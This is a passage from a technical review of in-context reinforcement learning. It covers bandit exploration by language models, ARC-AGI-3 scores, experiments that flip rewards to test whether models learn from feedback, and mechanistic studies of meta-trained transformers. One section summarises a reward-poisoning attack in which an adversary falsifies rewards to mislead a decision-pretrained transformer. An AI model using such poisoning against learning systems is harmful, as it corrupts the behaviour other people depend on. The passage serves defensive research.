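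Both studies measured success on separate problems. Neither tested whether a model did better on a second attempt because of the score on its first. But the *daVinci-Dev* runs would allow a cheaper version of the experiment. They average about 42,000 tokens, so four attempts at the same task would fit in the 256,000-token context that Singhal and colleagues used. One model could train on the four attempts in a single sequence, with the failures first and the test results between attempts. Another could train on the same attempts in separate sequences, so that it never had the earlier attempts in context.

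## Do language models explore when they must learn from rewards?

No one has run that experiment yet, but researchers have tested how existing language models choose in tasks that require exploration. Most of these tasks are bandits, which have only one state, so the agent has nothing to navigate or plan. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) notes that this isolates the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. The agent receives a reward only for the option it picks, so it has to try other options to find out whether they are better.

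### Two ways to fail at a bandit

Suppose a bandit has five arms, where the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.4. An agent can fail by settling on a worse arm too early. The Greedy algorithm, which tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the highest average so far, often fails this way. If the best arm gives nothing on its first try and some other arm gives a reward, the best arm's average stays at 0 while the other arm's stays above 0, so Greedy never tries the best arm again. This happens in 35% of runs, however long they last.

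An agent can also fail by choosing all the arms about equally often. It gathers plenty of evidence about which arm is best but doesn't use it, so it keeps losing 0.16 per choice on average.

UCB and Thompson sampling avoid both failures, so they serve as yardsticks. In UCB1, a common version of UCB, the score of each arm is

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of choices so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm. Suppose that after 30 choices one arm has an average of 0.6 over 25 tries and another has an average of 0.4 over 5 tries. Their scores are 1.12 and 1.57, so UCB1 picks the arm with the lower average. Thompson sampling explores through its random draws from the posterior.

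### GPT-4 in 2024

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Llama 2 chat model on this five-armed bandit. All three models were post-trained. Before each choice, the model received a description of the task and the history so far. The prompts varied in five ways:

- The arms were buttons to press or advertisements to show.
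- The prompt hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation, or it didn't.
- The history was a raw list of choices and rewards, or a summary with the number of tries and average reward for each arm.
- The model named one arm or gave a probability for each.
- The model answered directly or reasoned first (chain of thought).

This makes 32 prompts, but GPT-4 was so expensive that the main experiment tested only ten representative configurations of it. Most runs lasted 100 choices, which is too few to tell good methods from bad ones by their reward. GPT-4 with the simplest prompt even earned a higher median reward than Thompson sampling. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore measured the two failures directly. The first measure is the share of runs in which the agent never picked the best arm in the second half of the run. The second is how often the agent picked its least-used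 arm, scaled so that 1 means it used all the arms equally.

| Method | Runs that dropped the best arm | Evenness of choices | Choices of the arm with the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, simplest prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, summary only | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| GPT-4, probabilities only | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
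| GPT-4, hint, summary and chain of thought | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

Only the configuration in the last row avoided both failures. It also needed a second reminder to reason at the end of the prompt, without which 30% of runs dropped the best arm. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the simplest prompt to 500 choices, more than 60% of runs dropped the best arm, and the reward fell well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4. On an easier bandit, with four arms and a larger gap between them, most GPT-4 prompts did well by behaving much like Greedy.

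### What the summary did for the model

In a bandit, the number of tries and the average reward for each arm are a sufficient statistic, so the summary lost no information relevant to choosing an arm. The model no longer had to count or average, and the summary removed the order of the results, which can affect language models. But it gave the model no reason to explore, and with the summary alone, GPT-4 picked the arm with the best average 99% of the time.

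The evidence that the successful prompt needed the summary is weak. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran that prompt 40 times, with 200 choices per run, and then repeated the test with the raw history in place of the summary. The model stopped choosing the best arm in about one run with the summary and about five without it. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the two prompts were equally good. The raw history also led to a higher median reward, because the model with the summary used more of its choices to explore.

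Writing a summary also requires knowing in advance which statistics matter. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that averages compress the history very little when there are so many arms or situations that the agent meets each one only a few times. In Dark Room, a useful summary would list the squares already visited, but its writer would have to know that the reward depends on position.

### When the names of the arms matter more than the rewards

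Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three newer post-trained models a simpler problem. The model made ten choices among three arms, whose rewards were fixed at 75, 50 and 25. The prompt summarized the history but did not mention exploration. Only the names of the arms varied. They included random strings such as "f4tjo5", ranks such as "Highest Reward", and words of praise or disapproval such as "fabulous" and "awful". In a scenario about recommending clothes, some arms were garments that did or did not suit the weather. The names were helpful if the best arm had the most attractive one, and misleading if the worst arm did.

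Austin and colleagues scored regret from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. Trying each arm once costs 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500, or 0.15, which is also what UCB1 scored. These are the average results of ten runs in the clothing scenario:

| Names of the arms | Qwen3-32B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
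| Ranks, helpful | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, misleading | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Praise and disapproval, helpful | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Praise and disapproval, misleading | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Garments, helpful | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Garments, misleading | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

With misleading ranks, OLMo chose the worst arm every time in all ten runs. This was partly because it relied on a false label. A model that receives 25 from an arm called "Highest Reward" has no evidence that another arm gives more. The results for praise and disapproval are harder to explain this way, because a word like "fabulous" doesn't describe the size of the reward. The effects were usually smaller in the other two scenarios, where Gemini nearly always tried every arm and then kept choosing the best one.

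The sign of the rewards also mattered. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every payoff, the differences between the arms stayed the same, but the models explored much more. In a farming scenario with random names, OLMo's regret fell from 0.47 to 0.14. Negative scores in text are usually bad news, so negative rewards may have prompted the models to try something else.

Telling a model to explore had a similar effect. In the clothing scenario with misleading ranks, OLMo's regret fell from 1.00 to 0.25 when the prompt warned that names might mislead and added "Make sure to explore". The warning alone reduced it only to 0.87, so OLMo could explore but seldom did unless told to. Gemini mostly explored without the instruction, and adding it often raised regret slightly. The gap between the models may be partly due to reasoning length, since OLMo and Qwen were limited to 150 tokens and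 Gemini had no limit.

The summary made a clearer difference for Qwen than for GPT-4. In the farming scenario with random names, Qwen tried all three arms in every run with the summary, and its regret was 0.15. With the raw history, it tried two arms on average, and its regret was 0.38.

Ten choices with fixed payoffs mainly test whether a model tries each arm, not whether it would return to an arm that was unlucky at first. However, Austin and colleagues found similar biases when they added noise, and models also committed early in other tests on bandits with random rewards. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, models that had to infer the need to explore often settled on a worse arm. *TextBandit* (2025) reports that small open models, tested without chain of thought, tended to stay with an option they had first picked at random. Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, but the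 larger Qwen3-8B did so only 37.5% of the time, so size alone does not explain the differences.

### Games without instructions

No one appears to have published a bandit test of the strongest models of late 2026. The best evidence about them comes from ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment to learn what the actions do and what completes a level. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

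The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the human baseline for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. The score for a level is the baseline player's number of actions divided by the model's, squared, with a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1%. A model can therefore score low because it explores slowly or because it doesn't explore at all.

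In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2% in the standard setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

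In the standard setup, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other setup also carries over the model's reasoning and condenses old parts of a long conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, a similar change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%. An agent that loses its conclusions after every move has to work them out again, much as Ma and colleagues' short-context transformer had to explore a bandit again after an interruption. The added settings resemble the summary given to GPT-4 in 2024, but experimenters chose the statistics in that summary, whereas these settings are general and OpenAI did not build them for the games. ARC Prize also observed GPT-6 Astra inventing its own shorthand for the rules and state of each game.

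Structure added outside the model can still make a large difference. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the moves so far and use it to plan. The score on the public games reached 99% in July, though they reran games with low scores and kept the better result.

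ARC-AGI-3 also tests perception and planning. *DiG-bench* (2026) partly separates these abilities from rule discovery. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, completed every level of five text games with logic similar to that of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. In another text game, it completed seven of eight levels when it had the rules and only two when it had to discover them. Part of the early failure on ARC-AGI-3 therefore probably came from the visual format and strict scoring, but discovering rules was also difficult.

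These games give little reward except for completing a level, so a player learns mostly from how the grid changes after each action. High scores show that the leading models can explore without instructions, but are weaker evidence of how well the models learn from graded rewards.

### Comparison with meta-trained networks

No study appears to have run both kinds of model on the same bandits, but one experiment on each used five arms and 100 choices. RL² matched the Gittins index, and GPT-4 with its best prompt had the same median reward as Thompson sampling. The payoffs differed, so the total rewards are not comparable. RL² succeeded from the raw history, with no hint, after training on many bandits of the same kind. When GPT-4 was given the raw history and the simplest prompt, it stopped choosing the best arm in half of its runs.

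A meta-trained network's input contains no words, but the network can learn a similar bias. In Laskin and colleagues' experiment, RL² learned to prefer odd-numbered arms. This preference, like a language model's preference for an arm called "Highest Reward", reflects what was usually true in training. Experimenters choose the bandits used for meta-training and can balance them, but nobody designed the associations in natural text for bandit tasks.

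Language models can learn a wider range of tasks than meta-trained networks. The networks trained on Dark Room or bandits learn new tasks only within those families, while GPT-6.2 Astra can learn many games with different rules and goals.

Post-training may explain much of that range. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public and could have used reinforcement learning on similar puzzles, though Anthropic has not explained the gain. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Further training can improve exploration. If the leading models practised on many interactive games, they are partly meta-trained, and their scores would be weak evidence that pretraining on natural text teaches exploration. Tests of base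 models would be more informative, but nearly all the models in these experiments were post-trained. One exception, Phi-2, which Microsoft released without instruction training, chose the best arm 25.4% of the time in *TextBandit*, the lowest rate of the four models.

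## Do language models learn from rewards or copy what is in the context?

A language model can improve on an earlier program or essay by copying and varying it, whatever its score. To find out whether the model also learns from the scores, experimenters have to change the scores while keeping the attempts the same. They also have to separate the model's effect from that of any surrounding software that uses the scores to choose what goes into the context.

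### Programs that use the rewards for the model

In *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022) had Codex, a language model trained on program code, learn six small tasks without changing its weights. Policy iteration is a standard method that alternates between estimating how good each action is under the current policy and changing the policy to favour the best actions. Their version has three steps.

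1. For each possible action, Codex simulates the rest of the episode. It predicts the rewards, the next states, the end of the episode and its own later actions, using examples from past episodes in its prompt.
2. A program adds up the predicted rewards, counting later ones for less, and takes the action with the highest total.
3. The finished episode joins the store of examples, so later simulations start from better behaviour.

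In the simplest task, the agent stands on one of eight squares in a row. It can move left, move right or "try" its square. Trying ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 only on the goal square. If the agent is one square to the left of the goal and the discount factor is 0.8, the predicted total reward is 0 for trying at once and 0.8 for moving right and then trying, so the program moves right.

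Unlike Q-learning and direct imitation of successful episodes, this method found good policies on all six tasks. Of five language models, only the largest version of Codex learned consistently. The other four learned nothing beyond the row-of-squares task, though some of them differed from it in training data as well as size.

The rewards clearly drive the improvement here, but Codex only has to predict them. Ordinary code compares the total predicted rewards and picks the action. The prompts also contain hints, such as whether the current square is the goal.

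*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* lets the model choose its own actions. The post-trained model must sort queries into categories, such as 77 kinds of banking request, without a list of the categories in the prompt. After each answer, it receives feedback on whether it was right, then gets the next query. The most stable method included only right answers in the context, and randomly selected a tenth of them anew for each query to encourage exploration. Over 10,000 banking queries, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on separate test queries rose from 6.2% to 72.2%.

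Here, too, a program uses the rewards, because it removes the wrong answers. The model has to hit on right answers in the first place, but after that it has a prompt full of correct examples. The versions that kept the wrong answers say more about whether the model itself uses feedback. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, again with a random tenth of the eligible answers in each prompt:

| Answers and feedback in the context | Banking, 77 categories | CLINC150, 150 categories |
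|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Right answers only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| All answers, true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All answers, no feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All answers, inverted feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Wrong answers only | 21.4% | 20.8% |

The paper calls the gains without feedback or with inverted feedback negligible, but they range from 11 to 20 points, roughly 40 to 60% of the gain from true feedback on the same kind of context. Llama therefore improved partly because its context contained similar queries and its own answers, and partly because of the feedback. Replacing inverted feedback with true feedback added 18 points on the banking queries and 13 on CLINC150.

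The feedback mattered more when prior knowledge could not help. In another experiment, arbitrary numbers replaced the names of the categories, so a query gave no clue to its label. Without feedback, the models did not improve. With only right answers in the context, Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 rose from 0.8% to 27.6%.

### Improvement with scores alone

In each round, Song and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing the task, all earlier responses (both good and bad) with their numerical scores, and an instruction. In one version, they alternated between instructing the model to produce a completely different response and instructing it to produce one that would score higher.

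One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and, under a separate prompt, rated each step by how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. Within 50 rounds it solved 90% of 100 problems. Independent attempts solved 49%, even though an exact checker picked the best one. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best score averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 75 for independent attempts and 83 for a method in which the model criticises its own work in words.

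These results show that the growing context helps, but they are weaker evidence that the rewards do. When Song and colleagues removed the rewards, they also replaced the instruction to aim for a higher score with one asking only for something different each time, so either change could have caused the drop in performance. The only false rewards they tested were all zeros.

Their most interesting test used 30 research papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. The model received only a paper's title and had to write its abstract. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that the attempt reproduced. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, and two methods based on self-criticism reached 0.45 and 0.46. With scored attempts in the context, the model reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. Since it could not have memorised these abstracts, this looks like learning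 from the reward. But the measure does not penalise extra words, so longer abstracts tend to score higher. The test also did not include a comparison with false scores, which would have shown whether the model's attempts changed in the same way regardless of the reward.

Song and colleagues also measured how rewards affect attention in Qwen3-32B. They kept a set of attempts fixed, labelled each at random with a reward of 1 or 10, and measured how strongly each head attended to them. Attention varied with the reward in 29% of 2,048 heads, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Of these heads, 249 attended more to attempts labelled 10 and 348 attended more to attempts labelled 1. The rewards therefore affect the model's processing, but some heads may have responded to the different digits rather than to their meaning as rewards. The experiment also does not show that the rewards affect what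 the model writes.

### Changing the rewards and keeping the attempts

Kwon and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the rewards matter. In their main experiment, Qwen3.5-9B built up a record of its own attempts at 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks: ScienceWorld and two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For the Python problems, the reward is the share of tests a program passes. As the model collected more attempts, its scores rose along similar curves whether the rewards were true, flipped, random or missing.

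On the Python problems, final scores with true rewards were at most 0.037 higher than with random or missing rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only 40 tasks, the estimates are very uncertain. On HumanEval+, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of true over missing rewards runs from −0.056 to 0.130, so a gain of 0.13 is still possible.

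The model wrote its own attempts in this experiment, so the attempts in the context also differed between conditions. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every condition had the same five attempts. They tested six post-trained models on 30 problems from each Python benchmark, for a total of 360 problem-model pairs. A pair counted as reward-sensitive if true rewards led to a higher score than random rewards, flipped rewards and no context. Only 14 pairs qualified. In 133 pairs, the earlier attempts helped, but true rewards did no better than at least one kind of false reward. In the other 213, the attempts with true rewards did not improve the score.

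If the rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would still produce the highest score by chance in at least a third of the pairs that improved. The actual share was 14 out of 147, or less than 10%, probably because many scores tied, for instance when a program passed every test in all conditions, and ties counted against reward sensitivity. The experiment therefore shows that true rewards seldom made a visible difference on these problems, but it is a poor measure of how strongly the models respond to rewards. In contrast, when the model built up its own attempts, about half of the MBPP+ tasks that improved were reward-sensitive under the same definition.

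### How much a reward changes copying

A more sensitive measure is the probability that the model writes an earlier attempt again. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts in the context of Qwen3.5-9B and tracked the one with the lowest reward and the one with the highest. For an attempt τ in a set of attempts M, they computed

Δ = log P(τ | task, M) − log P(τ | task, M without τ)

averaged over the tokens of τ. A value of 0.416 means that including the attempt multiplies the probability of each of its tokens by about 1.5. They also generated 500 programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as the tracked attempt.

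| Context | Δ, worst attempt | Δ, best attempt | Copies of worst | Copies of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Tracked attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

In every comparison of true and flipped rewards, the true reward made the worst attempt less likely and the best attempt more likely, and the flipped reward did the opposite, as reinforcement learning would predict. But the effect was small. Adding a reward changed Δ by at most 0.058, 14% of the 0.416 that came from showing the worst attempt at all. Even when the worst attempt appeared with its low score, the model copied it more than three times as often as it would have written it unprompted.

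The figure of 14% compares a rewarded attempt with an unrewarded one. Flipping the true reward changes Δ for the worst attempt by 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. The reward matters more for the best attempt. Showing that attempt without a reward raised the rate of copying by 0.7 percentage points, while flipping the true reward changed the rate by 1.4 points. (The paper's appendix gives 2.4% instead of 1.6% for the flipped case, which would reduce this difference to 0.6 points.) By this measure, the reward had about as much influence as the presence of the attempt.

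Position had a much larger effect than either. When the best attempt came last in the context, the model copied it 13.2% of the time instead of 3.0%. Adding five more copies of it raised the rate to 22.8%. Moving the worst attempt to the end only raised its rate from 2.5% to 3.2%, so the model tended to copy the most recent attempt only when it was a good one. It may have relied on the reward to identify good attempts, or it may have recognised good code. Putting the best attempt last with a flipped reward would separate these explanations, but Kwon and colleagues do not report that combination.

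The model was also hard to steer away from old attempts. With true rewards, 30.5% of its programs matched something in the context. Setting every reward to zero reduced this only to about 27%, and telling the model to try a different direction left it at about 30%. An agent that keeps a record of its failures may therefore repeat them instead of exploring. Having the model write a short thought before its answer worked better. It then copied the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%.

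### Shuffled and broken attempts

To test what the model takes from its earlier attempts, Kwon and colleagues damaged them in several ways and measured the average score on the next attempt. On MBPP+, the model scored 0.245 with its own intact attempts in the context. It scored 0.243 when the lines in the middle of each program were in random order, 0.251 when each program mixed lines from two others, and 0.242 when a stray token made the programs impossible to run. The score fell to 0.122 when the programs were written for a different problem.

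Kwon and colleagues conclude that the form of an attempt and its relevance to the task matter more than its correctness. But a shuffled program still contains the right function names and most of the right expressions, and a capable model may be able to put them back in order. The results also include no score for an empty context, so we can't tell whether the intact attempts helped. If they didn't, we wouldn't expect damaging them to lower the score.

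The evidence that relevance matters is weaker in ScienceWorld, where scores can be negative. The model averaged −42.2 with its own attempts at the task and −43.0 with attempts at a different task, a difference well within the variation between runs. Only random actions did much worse, at −68.2.

### The parallel with labels in few-shot prompts

Kwon and colleagues see their results as a new case of an older finding. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave language models prompts with 16 labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They used 26 datasets and models with up to 175 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. The text of the examples mattered more. In three of the four setups, replacing it with unrelated sentences lowered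 scores by 3 to 16 points. Their explanation is that the models could already do the tasks and used the examples mainly to identify the task and its format.

A random label is often correct by chance, so randomizing labels is a milder change than flipping them. When every label was wrong, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J's score on classification tasks fell by nearly 10 points but stayed above its score without examples. A reply from the same year, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, found that inverted labels substantially lower performance on classification. Another reply, *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), argues that larger models do use the labels, even when the labels contradict what the models learned in pretraining.

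Min and colleagues also tested MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 trained further on many language tasks to learn from examples in its prompt. Like the meta-trained networks, it was therefore trained to learn in context. Yet giving the examples random labels lowered its scores by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, less than for the ordinary language models. So training a model to learn in context does not necessarily make it use the feedback there. MetaICL could probably solve many of its training tasks from the text and the set of possible labels, without learning the link between inputs and labels. By contrast, a network trained on random walks through Dark Room cannot succeed without using the rewards.

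### Where the conclusion may not hold

The same reasoning limits what the Python experiments can show. A problem statement explains what the program should do, so a model can often judge an earlier attempt by reading it. A score then adds little, and a false score contradicts what the model can work out for itself. A model that ignores the score here may still use rewards when it has no other evidence, as the queries with numbered labels suggest. GPT-4's choices in bandits also suggest this, since it nearly always picked the arm with the best average when given a summary of the results.

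Each Python problem also involves a single action, writing the whole program, and gets one score at the end, so the model doesn't have to work out which of several steps earned the reward. ScienceWorld does require this, but neither the experiment with fixed attempts nor the analysis of copying included it. In the Game of 24, Song and colleagues attached a rating to each step, which gives a model more information than one score for a whole program.

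The wording of the feedback and the prompt may also matter. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with four phrases from "failure" to "success", flipping the phrases clearly lowered performance, whereas flipping the numbers had made no visible difference. The banking queries also came with feedback in words. The prompt for the Python problems gave the scores but did not tell the model to use them, and it asked for code only. Both choices probably weakened the effect of the rewards, given how much a short written thought changed what the model copied.

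The experiments also exclude methods in which a model writes notes on the lessons from its attempts and later reads the notes instead of the raw attempts. With only these notes in context, the model's programs matched earlier attempts about 12% of the time, less than the 16% with no context. In ScienceWorld, notes led to about the same scores as raw attempts with true rewards. A summary that records why an attempt failed may let a model learn from the failure without making it more likely to repeat the attempt.

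Finally, the three open models had between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and the other three were small commercial models of undisclosed size, such as GPT-5 mini. None is known to exceed 100 billion parameters. If the use of rewards grows with size, as the use of labels seems to, these experiments would not have shown it. The query experiments do not show whether it does, because the larger Qwen2.5 models reached higher accuracy with only right answers in the context and may have been better at learning from correct examples.

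### The missing test on meta-trained models

No published experiment seems to have given a meta-trained network fixed attempts and flipped their rewards. When Wang and colleagues tested their 2016 bandit networks, they removed the rewards instead of flipping them and let the networks choose their own actions.

The nearest test is in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025). They trained a decision-pretrained transformer on five-armed bandits and then let an attacker falsify the rewards it received in 40% of its 500 choices. The attacker learned how much to add to or subtract from each arm's reward to do the most damage. The transformer's regret, measured with the true rewards, rose from 11.5 to 59.4, while choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. Under the same attack, Thompson sampling's regret rose more,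 from 8.7 to 97.7.

The false rewards clearly misled the network, so it does use rewards in the strong sense. But the size of the effect can't be compared with Kwon and colleagues' results, because each false reward changed the network's next choices and therefore the rest of its context, and the attacker could shift rewards by more than the true difference between the arms. How much a network relies on rewards also depends on its training. After further training against such attackers, the same kind of network had a regret of 24.8 under the attack that had raised regret to 59.4 without that training.

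A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same attempts. In Dark Room, experimenters could record a random walk, then keep the reward on the square where it occurred, move it to another square the agent visited, or remove it. A decision-pretrained transformer should head for the rewarded square if there is one. A language model could receive the same walk as text. Since the walk contains nothing worth copying, any preference for the rewarded square would have to come from the reward.

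The reverse experiment would be just as useful. Experimenters could give a transformer trained by algorithm distillation the late episodes of a learning history, where the route alone reveals the goal, and falsify the rewards. If the transformer still followed the route, that would show that both kinds of model ignore rewards when the attempts already contain the answer.

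## What do meta-trained reinforcement learners compute internally?

Falsifying the rewards in a network's input can show that the network uses them, but not how. A network that heads for the rewarded square may have estimated a value for every square, traced a route through the recorded squares, or worked out the direction of the goal. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined the activations of small transformers to find out which method they used. Theirs appears to be the most detailed published account of the mechanism in a meta-trained reinforcement learner.

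They trained three-layer transformers by Lee and colleagues' method, in which the network predicts the optimal action for a query state from a set of recorded interactions. Each interaction enters the context as a memory token. Some tasks were five-by-five grids with a reward on one square, and others were tree mazes in which every junction splits into two branches. Each environment uses its own set of vectors to represent states, so a network cannot learn during training which vector means the top left corner. The tests used sets of vectors that did not appear in training.

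### A map and an angle in the grid

In the grid, the network's method has three steps.

1. It places the states of the new environment on a spatial map that stays the same from one environment to the next.
2. It computes the angle from the query state to the goal.
3. It moves in the direction closest to that angle.

The evidence for the map comes from kernel alignment, which compares two sets of activations even when the inputs behind them have nothing in common. For each set, one first makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of squares. With 25 squares, the table has 625 entries. The alignment of two tables K and L is

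A(K, L) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

which equals 1 when both have the same pattern. Two environments may encode the corner squares by quite different vectors, but if the network treats corners as far apart and neighbours as close together in both, the alignment is high. Fang and Rajan found that the activations did line up across environments in this way.

A linear decoder can then reveal quantities such as the angle. It is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to a known quantity on some examples and tested on others. If it predicts the angle well on the test examples, the activations contain the angle in a form the next layer could easily use.

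Suppose the agent is on square (1, 1) and the goal is on (4, 3), three squares to the right and two up. The angle to the goal is about 34 degrees above horizontal, closer to right (0 degrees) than to up (90 degrees), so the agent moves right. In an open grid, moving in the direction closest to this angle always brings the agent one step nearer to the goal. The network can therefore select optimal actions without estimating values or planning a route.

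A network with a map should also be able to take shortcuts. Fang and Rajan tested this with contexts in which the recorded exploration never included the direct route. The network took the shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% expected by chance. A network that could only link recorded steps would have had to take a longer route. The test used two fixed layouts with 100 environments each, so it shows that the ability carries over to new encodings but is weaker evidence that it carries over to other arrangements of the squares.

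### Tags on the critical path in the tree

Knowing the direction of the goal helps little in a tree maze, because two neighbouring branches may connect only at the root. The maze had 127 states, the size of a binary tree with seven levels. From most of them, the right move is back toward the root. Going left or right is optimal in only six states, the junctions on the way from the root to the reward, which make up the critical path. A network that always moved back toward the root would choose correctly in about 94% of states but never reach the reward from the root, so average accuracy over all states is a poor measure of whether a network can find the reward.

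The network solves this by tagging the memory tokens on the critical path. Suppose the route from the root to the reward is left, right, right, with each turn recorded in a token for its junction. The network first tags the token for the third junction, which is next to the reward, then the second junction's token and then the root's. At decision time, it reads these tags. If the agent is at the second junction, the tagged token for that junction indicates that it should turn right. If no tagged token matches the agent's position, the agent is on a wrong branch and should go back.

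Fang and Rajan used integrated gradients to trace decisions to particular memory tokens. The method starts from a neutral input x′, changes it gradually into the real input x, and adds up how much each part of the input changes the output F along the way:

contribution of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here F could be the network's score for turning right. The parts' contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so each one is a share of that difference in score.

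Attribution of this kind suggests which tokens affect the action, and attention ablation tests whether they do. Experimenters set chosen attention proportions to zero, so that one token can no longer receive information directly from another, and check whether the action changes.

Three layers cannot tag six junctions if each layer extends the tags by only one junction, so the network must cover several junctions per layer or use something else, such as the order of the steps in the recorded exploration.

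### Evidence against value learning and path planning

If the network learned values, it should have one for every state in the tree. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the root, six steps from the reward, would have a value of 0.59, and the end of a branch in the other half of the maze would have a value of 0.31. Fang and Rajan could decode these values only for states within two or three steps of the reward (one or two, according to their appendix). Only six of the 127 states, including the rewarded one, are within three steps of a reward at the end of a branch. The network also chose actions well in parts of the maze where they could not decode values from its activations.

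A linear decoder could miss values stored in a more complicated form, but there is little reason to expect a network that learned by temporal difference updates to store values differently near the reward and farther from it. The tree also suits this test better than the grid. A network with a map of the grid already has most of the information a decoder needs to calculate distance from the goal, so value might be decodable there even if the network never used it.

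If the agent instead planned a path at decision time, it would follow recorded steps from its current state to the goal, or backward from the goal, and would need the states in between. Fang and Rajan found that the network still made its choice when they masked those intermediate states, so it does not trace the route when it decides.

The network still does something like a search. It spreads tags outward from the reward, which is much like planning backwards from a goal, except that it happens while the network processes its memories. This also resembles the temporal difference networks of Wang and colleagues, in which each layer passes value one step back from the reward. But a tag records only that a junction is on the way to the reward, not how much reward to expect from there.

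### Computation stored in memory tokens

A memory token starts out as a record of one step. Each layer then adds to its vector, so by the later layers the token also holds results computed from other tokens, such as a position on the map or a tag. Fang and Rajan describe these as cached computations, which the network retrieves when it has to act. They suggest that episodic memory, the brain's record of particular experiences, may store computed results as well as raw experience.

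| Method | Stored before the decision | Work left for the decision | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | A value for each state | Compare the values of neighbouring states | Values decodable only near the reward |
| Path planning | The recorded steps | Trace a route to the goal | Masking intermediate states does not prevent the choice |
| Cached computation | The recorded steps, with map positions or tags added | Combine these with the current state | Fits both results |

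The tags in the tree depend on where the reward is but not on where the agent is, so the network can use the same tags for any query state and needs only a little more computation for each decision. Value learning has the same advantage because values don't depend on the agent's position either, whereas a planner has to search again from each new state.

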